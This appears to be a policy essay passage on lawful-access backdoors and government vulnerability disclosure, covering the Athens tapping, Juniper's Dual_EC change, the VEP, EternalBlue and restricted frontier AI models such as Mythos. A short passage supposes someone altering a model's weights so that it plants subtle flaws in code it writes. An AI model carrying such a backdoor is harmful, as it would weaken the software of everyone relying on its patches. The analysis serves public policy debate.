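Telephone companies can tap customers' calls when a court orders it. In the Ericsson exchanges that Vodafone used in Greece, one program copied the call to a police line, and a separate management program recorded who had requested each tap. An auditor could compare the taps with the recorded requests, and a tap without a matching request would be suspicious.

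Vodafone had not bought the management program, but *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, established from parliamentary testimony and technical documents that an upgrade in early 2003 installed the tapping program. The exchanges could then tap calls, but without the management program they had no list of requests to check the taps against.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders altered the software in three exchanges. Their code used the tapping program directly and sent copies of calls to prepaid "shadow" phones. It hid itself from the commands engineers used to list running programs. The intruders tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, senior military staff, journalists and peace activists. Encryption didn't protect the calls from this tapping, because it covered only the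 radio link between a phone and the nearest mast.

The intruders accidentally exposed themselves on 24 January 2005, when a fourth exchange began to report undelivered text messages as they were setting up test numbers in it. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson reported the rogue software on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive had the code removed four days later, which probably warned the intruders. The company later lost much of the remaining evidence when it upgraded two servers and routinely destroyed visitor books. Greece's decree on how lawful interception should work took effect on 10 March 2005, about two years after the interception capability arrived.

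It is not settled who carried out the tapping. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official, and The Intercept (2015) reported that the NSA was also involved. James Bamford, the journalist behind that investigation, said in a summary for the security conference DeepSec (2015) that the Greek government secretly agreed to the tapping for the Olympics, and that the NSA promised to remove the software afterwards but used it against Greek leaders. Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper, reported that a former senior US intelligence official had confirmed the NSA's role and the initial Greek approval.

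If Bamford is right about Athens, Greece let an ally use a reserved capability for one purpose and could not stop it from using the same capability for another. Better security against outsiders would not have prevented that, though an independent check on the list of tapped numbers might have.

### One changed number in Juniper's software

Encryption needs random numbers, because someone who can predict them can work out the keys. Dual_EC is a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST adopted as a standard in 2006. It uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result is practically impossible.

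At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It outputs most of the point sQ and derives its next secret from sP. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

Someone who sees the output and knows d can therefore calculate the generator's next secret and use it to predict every later number. The output looks random to anyone without d. Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

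The US company Juniper Networks had been using Dual_EC since October 2008 in devices that encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper said this was safe because it used its own Q and passed the output through a second generator. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) took the software apart and found that a programming error had stopped the second generator from ever running. In the release that added Dual_EC, Juniper had also lengthened a random number that its devices sent openly at the start of each connection from 20 bytes to 32, and an attacker needs at least 26 for the calculation to be practical.

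In 2012, intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q, a point used by its random number generator, with a different one. They presumably knew d, the secret number that went with the new Q, so they could read traffic they intercepted from any device running the altered version. Replacing Q meant they didn't need to steal the original d. Juniper found the change during a code review in December 2015, after sending it to customers for more than three years. The US government was one of the users. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by putting their own Q into a Juniper device and decrypting its connections.

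Juniper has not explained how it chose its original Q, so nobody outside the company can tell whether anyone could read the traffic before 2012. The case is an imperfect example of exceptional access, since Juniper may never have intended any. But a deliberate scheme would use the same mechanism, which made the intruders' work much easier. Building secret access from nothing usually takes extensive changes that a colleague might notice, but the intruders needed to change only one constant and the expected answer to a self-test. The laboratory that certified the software for government use had missed the programming error too.

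### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 law, CALEA, requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into several carriers. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. It also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

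Preneel's 2026 lecture slides, *The ongoing crypto wars*, list Salt Typhoon with Athens and Juniper as evidence against built-in access. Salt Typhoon is good evidence that foreign spies want access to wiretap systems. The list of people under surveillance can be more valuable than their calls, because a foreign government can learn from it which of its agents have been discovered. Chinese hackers had earlier broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for that reason.

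But the hackers seem to have entered the carriers through ordinary flaws in network equipment. Without CALEA they could still have stolen call records and probably listened to some calls, though the law gave them something extra to steal once they were inside. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, later said her agency had come across the group on federal networks before connecting it with the intrusions at the carriers.

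### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Diffie, Rivest and Schneier, set out the general case against exceptional access in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They asked whether companies could build access for the police without making everybody less secure, and didn't object to lawful surveillance as such. Their argument has four main premises.

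1. Secure systems destroy their keys soon after use, whereas exceptional access requires somebody to keep a way of decrypting old messages.
2. Exceptional access makes software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. Secrecy makes those flaws harder to find.
3. Whoever holds the keys becomes a target, and a single theft can expose everyone whose data the keys unlock.
4. People use the same software in many countries, so many governments will demand access, and there is no agreed way to decide which should get it.

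A general requirement for exceptional access would create serious new risks, and lawmakers should reject it unless someone produces a concrete design that deals with them.

The practice of destroying keys is called forward secrecy. A thief who breaks into a server that uses forward secrecy can read only the messages sent from the break-in until someone stops it. If the police hold a master key, a thief who steals it can also read every old message that anyone has recorded. An organisation would normally keep such a valuable key offline or split it between several people, but Abelson and colleagues think this would be impractical here because the police want data quickly.

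Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from scandals, which show that built-in access can go wrong but not how often. One of the paper's examples avoids this problem. The NSA examined telephone switches built to allow wiretapping and found security problems in every switch submitted for testing. Most complicated products have some flaws, so the wiretapping features may not have caused all of these problems. But the finding suggests that the makers had not managed to build secure access even for telephone networks, which are simpler than the market for phone apps.

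The paper puts the burden of proof on those who want access. It does not prove that every possible design must fail, although people sometimes overstate its conclusion. In 2015 no government had published a design detailed enough to test.

### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has since tested the premise about many countries. Under its Investigatory Powers Act, the Home Office can issue technical capability notices. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group challenging the powers in court, describes these as secret orders that compel companies to change their services so that the state can use its surveillance powers.

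Early in 2025, news reports revealed that Apple had received a British government order concerning Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud backups, photos and other files on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read those files even under a court order. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that February. It said it had never built a back door or master key and never would, The Record reported.

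The first order would apparently have given Apple the capability to access iCloud customers' data anywhere in the world, according to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The US government objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Home Office reportedly issued another order a month later. It covers only users in the UK, according to Constantin (2026) in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. A tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

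On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, which the government had refused to admit for almost two years. The government had argued that confirming this would damage national security. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that the judges disagreed because newspapers had already reported it from official sources and confirmation would tell hostile groups little new. The contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

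New customers in Britain still cannot use Apple's optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud files. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, though Apple had set no deadline by late November. Anyone who obtains the keys on Apple's servers will then be able to read their files. There is no evidence that a thief has done so.

Britain issued the narrower order under pressure from a powerful ally, not under any agreed rule about which government may read whose backups. Secrecy also limited outside scrutiny. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

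### The case for access

People can accept that all of this happened and still support exceptional access. Police investigate murders, terrorist plots and the sexual abuse of children, and encryption can hide the only evidence. Refusing access therefore also has victims, even if nobody can identify them. A judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or post, and the British government sees no reason to treat the online world differently. In a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), it also said that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, not technology companies.

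It's hard to tell how many cases investigators lose to encryption. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible, but this did not happen. Blaze cites the official US count for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and still got the evidence every time. They could usually find an unencrypted copy on somebody's computer. But these figures are old, and phones and messaging services now encrypt far more by default. The count also omits wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful.

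The public record of failures may also be misleading. Newspapers report that a prime minister's phone was tapped, but few people hear about an ordinary wiretap that helped find a kidnapper. Police in one country used lawful interception thousands of times in a single year, and only a handful of serious abuses are known worldwide. However, intruders try to stay hidden, so there may be other cases that nobody has found. The Athens tapping lasted over five months before a faulty text message exposed it, and Juniper's altered code went undetected for three years. Because secrecy hides both successes and failures, nobody outside government can calculate a reliable failure rate.

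In 2018, the US National Academies published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, which recommended neither requiring nor rejecting government access to encrypted data. It listed questions to ask of any proposal, including how well it would work for investigators, how it would affect the security of other people's data, what it would cost, how other countries would respond and who would oversee it. These questions are a better test than asking whether access is safe in the abstract, but they don't settle how much added risk to the public is worth accepting to solve one crime.

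In the same year, two technical officials at GCHQ, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, suggested a way to listen without breaking encryption. A messaging company would silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation as an extra recipient. Each use would target a particular conversation, and there would be no master key that could unlock everyone's old messages.

But the company would have to hide the extra member from the people in the conversation. Users rely on the service to tell them whose keys they are encrypting to, and an intruder or dishonest employee who controlled that system could add listeners too. The risk is probably smaller than with a stolen master key, since a newly added listener would normally see only later messages. Levy and Robinson also argued that any scheme's details would probably become public and that not all criminals would switch services as a result. If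 they were right, a government could publish its design and let outsiders look for flaws, which is much of what Abelson and colleagues had asked for.

### What carries over to a state-only model

A model that only governments could use would be as attractive a target as a store of master keys, and it would probably have more users. An escrow agency can lock its keys away between requests, but a model is useful only if analysts, military units, laboratories and contractors use it regularly. Outsiders got into Mythos on the day it was announced with the help of a contractor's access, and even the NSA has lost some of its hacking tools.

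Stealing a model does a different kind of harm from stealing a key, because the thief gets a tool for attacking that the restriction keeps from most of the people who need to defend themselves. In the simple race to find one flaw, this is the worst arrangement for the public, since attackers search with the model and defenders search without it. The government could make the race even again by using the model to search for flaws as actively as defenders would have, and reporting everything it found.

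Forward secrecy has no real equivalent for model weights, because an agency can't destroy a model it needs again tomorrow. Stolen weights lose some of their value as public models catch up, but this would take longer if governments restricted every new frontier model.

Some of the older safeguards might work better for models than they did for telephones. Clipper's designers split each key between two agencies, and a government could similarly require two agencies to approve any copying of a model's weights. The delay would matter less than it does for police, who may need a key within minutes, because copying a frontier model is rarely urgent. Access logs matter as much. Vodafone's exchanges could tap calls without the program that recorded who had requested each tap, so a government receiving a model should get the logging system at the same time. Someone other than the model's users should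 read the logs, particularly if allied governments also have access.

The main objection to exceptional access does not apply to restricting AI models to governments. A back door puts a possible weakness in every customer's phone, including the phones of people the police will never investigate. The order to Apple, for example, caused British iCloud customers to lose an existing protection. Keeping a model on a guarded server adds no flaws to anyone's devices. A hospital loses the chance to use the model to find flaws in its computers, but it faces a new danger only if someone steals the model or the government itself uses it to attack.

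That difference would shrink if the government used its model to write patches for everyone else. The intruders who broke into Juniper weakened thousands of connections by replacing one random-looking number with another. Someone who could alter the billions of numbers in a model might make it leave subtle flaws in the code it writes. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a frontier model, but checking the patches would require reviewers from outside the agency that runs the model.

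## What governments do with the flaws they find

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, which will write a patch and protect everyone who installs it. Or the agency can keep quiet and use the flaw to get into foreign computers. It can't do both for long, since a flaw is of little use against people who have patched it. An agency with exclusive use of a frontier model might face this choice thousands of times a year, so it matters how governments have decided so far.

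### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Few people had heard of the VEP until April 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years and had exploited it. The NSA denied this, as *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts. The White House then began explaining how it made such decisions, and in November 2017 it published a charter with most of the rules.

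A flaw enters the process if an agency has newly discovered it and it is not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor knows about it, even if no patch exists. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either disclosing or restricting it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with an interest in the flaw then has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, specialists have seven business days to resolve the disagreement. If they can't, it goes to the Equities Review Board.

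The board meets monthly and has members from ten bodies: the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. Software companies and the health department have no seat. If the board can't reach consensus, it decides by majority vote, and an agency that disagrees can appeal to the National Security Council.

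The default is to disclose a flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Members consider how widely people use the product, what harm an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. They also consider how useful the flaw is for spying or police work, whether another method would work, and how disclosure would affect relations with companies and allies. The published charter gives no weights for these considerations.

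If the board chooses disclosure, the agency should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year. It can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw, or telling people how to protect themselves without revealing it.

Some flaws never reach the board. Agreements with foreign or private partners can prevent an agency from submitting them, and the charter also exempts some sensitive operations, with the details in a classified annex. A 2016 case shows how the exemption for partners could work. The FBI paid an outside company to open an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought only the use of the method and didn't know how it worked. Such purchases are fairly common. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen,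 2025) describes a fragmented US market for zero-days in which middlemen with government connections raise prices and the government depends on foreign talent.

Soghoian thinks the process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption either. If so, the NSA could have known for years about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in late 2026 without any board having to consider telling the public. Nobody outside the classified world knows whether it did. Earlier disclosure would have given everyone more time to replace the affected encryption. Instead, a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

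The VEP is also only a policy. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2017 to write it into law, but Congress did not pass it, so a president can change the process without its approval.

### Thirty-nine disclosures in a year

Since 2019 the law has required an annual report on the process. The unclassified part for fiscal 2023, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, is three paragraphs long. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws that year, of which 29 were new and ten were reconsidered from earlier years. The number that vendors later patched is unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

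The ten reconsidered flaws show that the yearly review has some effect. But the public doesn't know how long the government had kept them, or whether it released them because the danger had grown or because it no longer found them useful.

The appendix also omits how many flaws the government kept. Jason Healey, then studying the question at Columbia University, estimated in 2016 that the stock was in the dozens and grew by fewer than ten a year. Many people had assumed it was in the hundreds or thousands. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. These figures are reasonably consistent. For example, if agencies disclosed 29 new flaws in fiscal 2023 and kept five, they disclosed 85%.

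Some of the disclosures have been important. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had found a critical flaw in a Windows 10 cryptographic library and reported it to Microsoft. Loomis and Scott (2021), in *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*, explain that the flaw would have let attackers read encrypted web traffic and pass off malicious software as Microsoft's own. By reporting the flaw, the NSA gave up the chance to make good use of it.

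Disclosing a high percentage of flaws is weak evidence of safety. The flaws an agency most wants to keep tend to be those it can exploit reliably in widely used software, and one of them can do more harm than hundreds of minor ones.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. It needed no password, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. The government has not said publicly whether the review board considered it during the years the NSA was using it.

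The NSA had some warning before EternalBlue leaked. The Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools in August 2016 and listed a set of Windows exploits for sale the following January. According to press reports, the NSA then alerted Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak, on 12 May 2017.

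WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the attackers demanded a few hundred dollars to unlock each computer's files. In England it disrupted around a third of hospital trusts. The National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost at £92 million. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, limited the damage by registering a web address he found in the program's code, which turned out to stop it from spreading. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

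NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It combined EternalBlue with a second leaked NSA exploit and a tool that stole passwords from a computer's memory. Though it looked like ransomware, its victims had no way to get their files back. It spread from Ukraine to hospitals, power companies, shipping companies and banks abroad, as the ACLU describes. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

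It's debatable how much of this to blame on the NSA's silence. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw in 2012, five years of updates and new computers would have left far fewer machines for WannaCry to infect. The NSA's responsibility for NotPetya is less clear, because NotPetya could use passwords stolen from one unpatched computer to enter patched ones, and Russia might have found another exploit. But even a small share of the $10 billion would be a large loss to weigh against the intelligence gained from one flaw.

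The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group known as Buckeye had been using versions of related NSA tools since March 2016, over a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Symantec suspected that Buckeye had captured the tools from an NSA attack on a network the group was watching. If so, a government can reveal a secret exploit just by using it.

### How likely somebody else is to find the same flaw

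The other risk is rediscovery, when somebody else finds the flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens, and their results differ by a factor of about three.

RAND examined 207 exploits for zero-day flaws that a private group had held at some point between 2002 and 2016. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. On average, a flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years before the flaw became public. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and the Android phone system, and checked how often two people had reported the same one. It estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws are discovered at least twice within a year.

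The difference comes largely from what each study counted. Professional exploit developers had chosen the flaws in RAND's collection for their usefulness, and probably preferred ones that others would struggle to find. RAND could also detect a rediscovery only when it became public, so it missed any case in which a criminal or a foreign agency found the same flaw and kept quiet. Its figure is therefore more like a minimum for that collection. Herr and colleagues studied products in which many researchers were hunting for flaws to earn rewards, often with the same tools, so duplicates were likely. Many of the flaws were also in new code, where developers had not yet fixed the easy mistakes.

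An intelligence agency's stock probably resembles RAND's sample more closely, but nobody outside can check. The choice of figure matters because the risk builds up. If the chance of rediscovery in one year is *p*, and stays the same from year to year, then

chance of rediscovery within n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance in one year | Within two years | Within five years | Time for the chance to reach 6% |
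|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 27% | One year |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | About three months |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | About one month |

The 50% row is hypothetical. At RAND's rate, if an agency keeps a flaw as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue, there is about a three in four chance that nobody else will have found it. At 20% a year, someone else usually will have, possibly without the agency knowing.

### What AI does to the rate

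AI should raise the rate of rediscovery, since far more people can now search software thoroughly. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count in which the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck's count of duplicates among Anthropic's findings is weaker evidence of the same trend. These counts suggest that RAND's old figure is too low for ordinary flaws, though they can't be converted into a yearly chance of rediscovery for a flaw in an agency's stock.

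AI is now finding some flaws in very widely used software. In November, the security firm Calif used AI to find a flaw in Java that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Oracle patched it, and CISA urged everyone to install the fix at once, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*. There is no sign that any agency had been keeping the flaw secret. If one had, the exploit would have lost most of its value within days, and the agency would have left Java's users exposed for very little benefit.

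If the rediscovery rate is higher, the VEP's yearly reviews look too infrequent. At 50% a year, the board would have to review each flaw about once a month to keep the risk between reviews as low as it is with annual reviews at RAND's rate.

AI may also make flaws easier to replace. DeSombre Bernsen reported in 2025 that working zero-day exploits were becoming harder and more expensive to produce, which gives agencies a reason to keep the ones they have. If a model can find a new flaw in an afternoon, an agency loses less by disclosing an old one. That could change once vendors have fixed most flaws in popular software, because each remaining flaw would be more valuable for spying and agencies would be more reluctant to disclose it.

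The chance that someone else finds the same flaw also depends on who has the model. If Microsoft and the NSA both search Windows with the same tool, Microsoft will probably find much of what the NSA finds. If only the NSA has it, outsiders will rarely rediscover those flaws while the restriction preserves its lead, and the agency can more plausibly argue that a flaw is safe to keep secret. Once a rival developer or an open-weight model catches up, outsiders could find a large part of the agency's stock within weeks. An agency still relying on last year's rediscovery rate would then badly underestimate the risk across its whole stock at once.

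### Reasons to keep some flaws

A government that disclosed every flaw it found would lose intelligence about foreign militaries, terrorists and other hackers. A former NSA employee called the intelligence gained through EternalBlue "unreal", which suggests that the loss could be large. The security specialists Dave Aitel and Matt Tait have argued that the VEP inherently harms American intelligence operations. Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replies that they judge the process by only one of its purposes. That criticism of their standard seems right to me, but it doesn't show that the intelligence lost is small.

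Police also use flaws to investigate suspects. Breaking into one suspect's phone through an existing flaw doesn't weaken anyone else's, so it is less risky for the public than the built-in access that the FBI and the British government have sought. In 2015, the FBI took over Playpen, a child abuse website that used the Tor network to hide its visitors' identities. The FBI ran the site for about two weeks and used an exploit to identify visitors, and at least 350 arrests in the United States followed.

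The same investigation shows why critics object. Keeping the flaw secret helped catch many offenders, but it may have left Firefox users at risk. Tor's browser is built on Firefox, and Mozilla asked a court to make the FBI reveal the flaw so that Mozilla could fix it if Firefox had it too. The court refused. In 2017, prosecutors dropped the case against one defendant rather than show his lawyers how the exploit worked.

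The best technical argument for keeping a flaw secret is that disclosure only helps if people install the fix. According to an analysis for Lawfare, a government that discloses a flaw gives up its own use of it, so disclosure does net harm if nobody then deploys a patch. Disclosure can also leave people who patch late worse off, since attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch.

The risk that users won't install patches is a good reason to take care when disclosing flaws in equipment that nobody updates. It is a much weaker reason for Windows or Chrome, where most users get the patch automatically. The argument also assumes that the government knows how many users install a patch after it discloses a flaw, but the US intelligence agencies don't collect those figures. They would need to do so before using low patching rates to justify keeping flaws secret.

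The argument is somewhat stronger in 2026 because the people who install patches are overwhelmed. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to handle bugs that Mythos had found, as Hendrix and Faler recount. Another thousand reports from the NSA might only lengthen the queue. That is a reason to report the worst flaws first, preferably with a tested patch, but it doesn't justify using the rest to break into computers.

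Most critics of the VEP accept that the government will keep a few flaws secret. The ACLU says it should do so in only a "small minority" of cases, and welcomes the range of considerations in the charter. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) criticizes the process for lacking accountability, transparency and public trust. War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, lists reforms that others have called for, including private-sector members, agreed standards, shorter retention and more frequent reassessment.

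### Britain and China

Britain published its own process in November 2018. GCHQ runs it, again starting from the assumption that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first. If the panel can't agree, the case goes to a board with members from other government departments. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, oversees the decisions. Officials review every flaw they keep secret at least once a year. The process doesn't cover flaws that an ally has shared after a similar review, or flaws in products that nobody supports any more. A judicial commissioner checks how the process works, which the American version lacks. But GCHQ is more clearly in charge of the British process than the NSA is of the VEP, and Britain publishes no count of disclosures comparable with the American 39.

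Since September 2021, China has required flaws to be reported to its industry ministry within two days, usually long before a patch exists. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that these reports can then reach organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Chinese spies may therefore get unpatched flaws that other people found. The rules also limit what researchers may share abroad. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the very serious Log4Shell flaw and reported it to the software's maintainers without promptly telling the industry ministry. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with the business.

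Some American officials are reluctant to disclose the flaws they find because foreign spies have access to others. But if China finds a flaw that the United States has kept secret, it can use it until the flaw is patched. Competition therefore gives governments a reason to want good exploits and also to fix the flaws a competitor is likely to find. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) warned that many other countries were probably finding and using zero-days without any formal process for protecting the public.

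### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA was among the organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview, and it kept that access despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It tested the model on Microsoft software and was impressed with its speed, according to a Bloomberg report that Curry (2026) summarises in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. Officials didn't say which bugs Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew about them. It's unclear whether any agency has used the model for attacks.

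Intelligence agencies have also used Mythos defensively. In June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found weaknesses in the agencies' own classified systems within hours. The Next Web (2026) cautions that this was an exercise and that the official did not say Mythos had exploited the weaknesses.

Microsoft was searching the same products with the same model. In April, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, according to a presentation described by ProPublica. A manager told engineers that they were in "a mad dash" to fix bugs as quickly as the model found them. If the NSA had found one of those 231 bugs and kept it secret, the agency could have used it only until Microsoft released a patch.

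This is an advantage of vetted access that doesn't depend on the NSA's good intentions. An agency can't keep a flaw to itself for long if the vendor has an equally good tool and the source code. Under state-only access, Microsoft would have needed the government's permission to run that search.

The NSA's several roles also make it difficult to treat the agency as a neutral judge. It runs the VEP's secretariat, uses flaws against foreign targets and, under the order of June 2026, decides which new models the government should see first. Its defensive branch found and reported the Windows 10 flaw, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether the offensive or defensive side prevails when they disagree.

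*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the US government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will soon find so many of them. Healey had estimated that the government's stock was small, and Michael Daniel had overseen the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, so neither is a habitual critic of the process. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency responders to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally.

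One practical reason to change the VEP is that it depends on meetings. If an agency submitted flaws as fast as Anthropic has been reporting them to open-source projects, the interagency specialists would receive about 730 a month. They could clear most of these for disclosure without a board meeting, since the board only needs to meet when someone wants to keep a flaw secret. But if the agency wanted to keep even one in ten, the board would face over 70 cases at each monthly meeting. Officials would then either rush their decisions or leave flaws undisclosed while the cases awaited review.

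### Gold Eagle

The government also opened a clearinghouse in mid-July for flaws found by other people. Trump's June order called for the clearinghouse, which is named Gold Eagle. It is meant to check reports of flaws, remove duplicates, and help get patches to the organisations that most need them. The Treasury Department leads it in consultation with officials including the directors of the NSA and CISA, according to the order as quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*.

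Taking part in Gold Eagle is voluntary. A 2015 law gave companies some legal protection for sharing information, but when Gold Eagle opened, Congress had authorised that protection only until 30 September, as K&L Gates warned clients in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

The clearinghouse receives reports through a system at CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that already coordinates repairs. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collected experts' doubts about the plan. Katie Moussouris, a longtime disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, said that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months for review. Dan Lorenc of the security firm Chainguard expected most people who find flaws to keep going to vendors first. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, saw no need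 for a new body and wanted the government to restaff CISA, which Congress had already given this job.

But Moussouris also thought that a clearinghouse could do real good if it checked reports before they reached maintainers, which Anthropic didn't have enough reviewers to do. Lorenc thought the government could usefully tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. Officials know more than most vendors about which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* was less hopeful that the government could fill this role, arguing that it still lacked the basic internal processes for dealing with flaws.

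A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a tempting target for thieves. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The Shadow Brokers leak and the intrusion into Mythos through a contractor's access are both reasons to take that risk seriously.

The VEP also doesn't cover flaws that the vendor already knows about. These count as publicly known, so they don't go to the review board. If the NSA learned of such a flaw through Gold Eagle, the VEP would not require anyone to decide whether the agency could use it before the patch arrived. No public evidence suggests that the NSA uses flaws this way, but doing so would be close to what people fear about China's reporting law. A published rule forbidding it would make companies more willing to report flaws.

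### If governments alone had the model

Today the NSA's choices affect only a small part of the public's security, because vendors, researchers and AI companies find and report most flaws themselves. If only states could use the newest models, companies could still find flaws with older ones, but flaws that only the newest models could find would not reach them unless a government agency chose to pass them on. The public would then benefit from the newest models mainly through the agency's disclosures.

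In the simple race between attackers and defenders, the public got much of the benefit even when the state disclosed only a quarter of its extra discoveries. So a restriction could do some good without full disclosure, but the government would have to disclose flaws on a scale the US has never attempted through the VEP. Thirty-nine flaws a year would be under 1% of the number Anthropic reported to open-source projects in seven months.

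A process designed for flaws found by frontier AI would send each one to the vendor automatically unless an agency made a case within a few days for keeping it secret. It would limit the number kept secret, require monthly reviews of them and let someone outside the intelligence agencies inspect the list. The government could also publish how many flaws it had kept and how many of the disclosed ones vendors had patched, since neither total would identify a flaw. Agencies would still need engineers to check findings and help write patches.

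Exclusive access would also give officials a new reason not to disclose flaws. Each flaw would look safe to keep secret because nobody else had a tool that could find it. Officials would be applying this "nobody but us" judgement to thousands of flaws at once. It would be most convincing in the first months of a restriction, when disclosure would help most because vendors would still have time to write patches before attackers got similar tools.

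## What a government with exclusive capability can do to its own people

A government that keeps a software flaw secret leaves its citizens exposed to other attackers. A government with exclusive access to a model could also use it directly against its citizens, to watch its critics, break into their phones or stay in power after losing an election. Governments could do these things before AI, but they needed many people to help.

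### Fewer people who can refuse

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time in a country of 16 million, and had even more informers. People had to open the letters, listen to the tapes and write the reports, but a language model can now do much of the reading and listening for very little money.

Police in some places already use software to choose whom to investigate. In Xinjiang, the Chinese police use a system that combines data from checkpoints, phones and officials' reports to flag people as suspicious, though officers still have to make the arrests. According to a leaked government bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what the bulletin called "education and training" and detained another 706.

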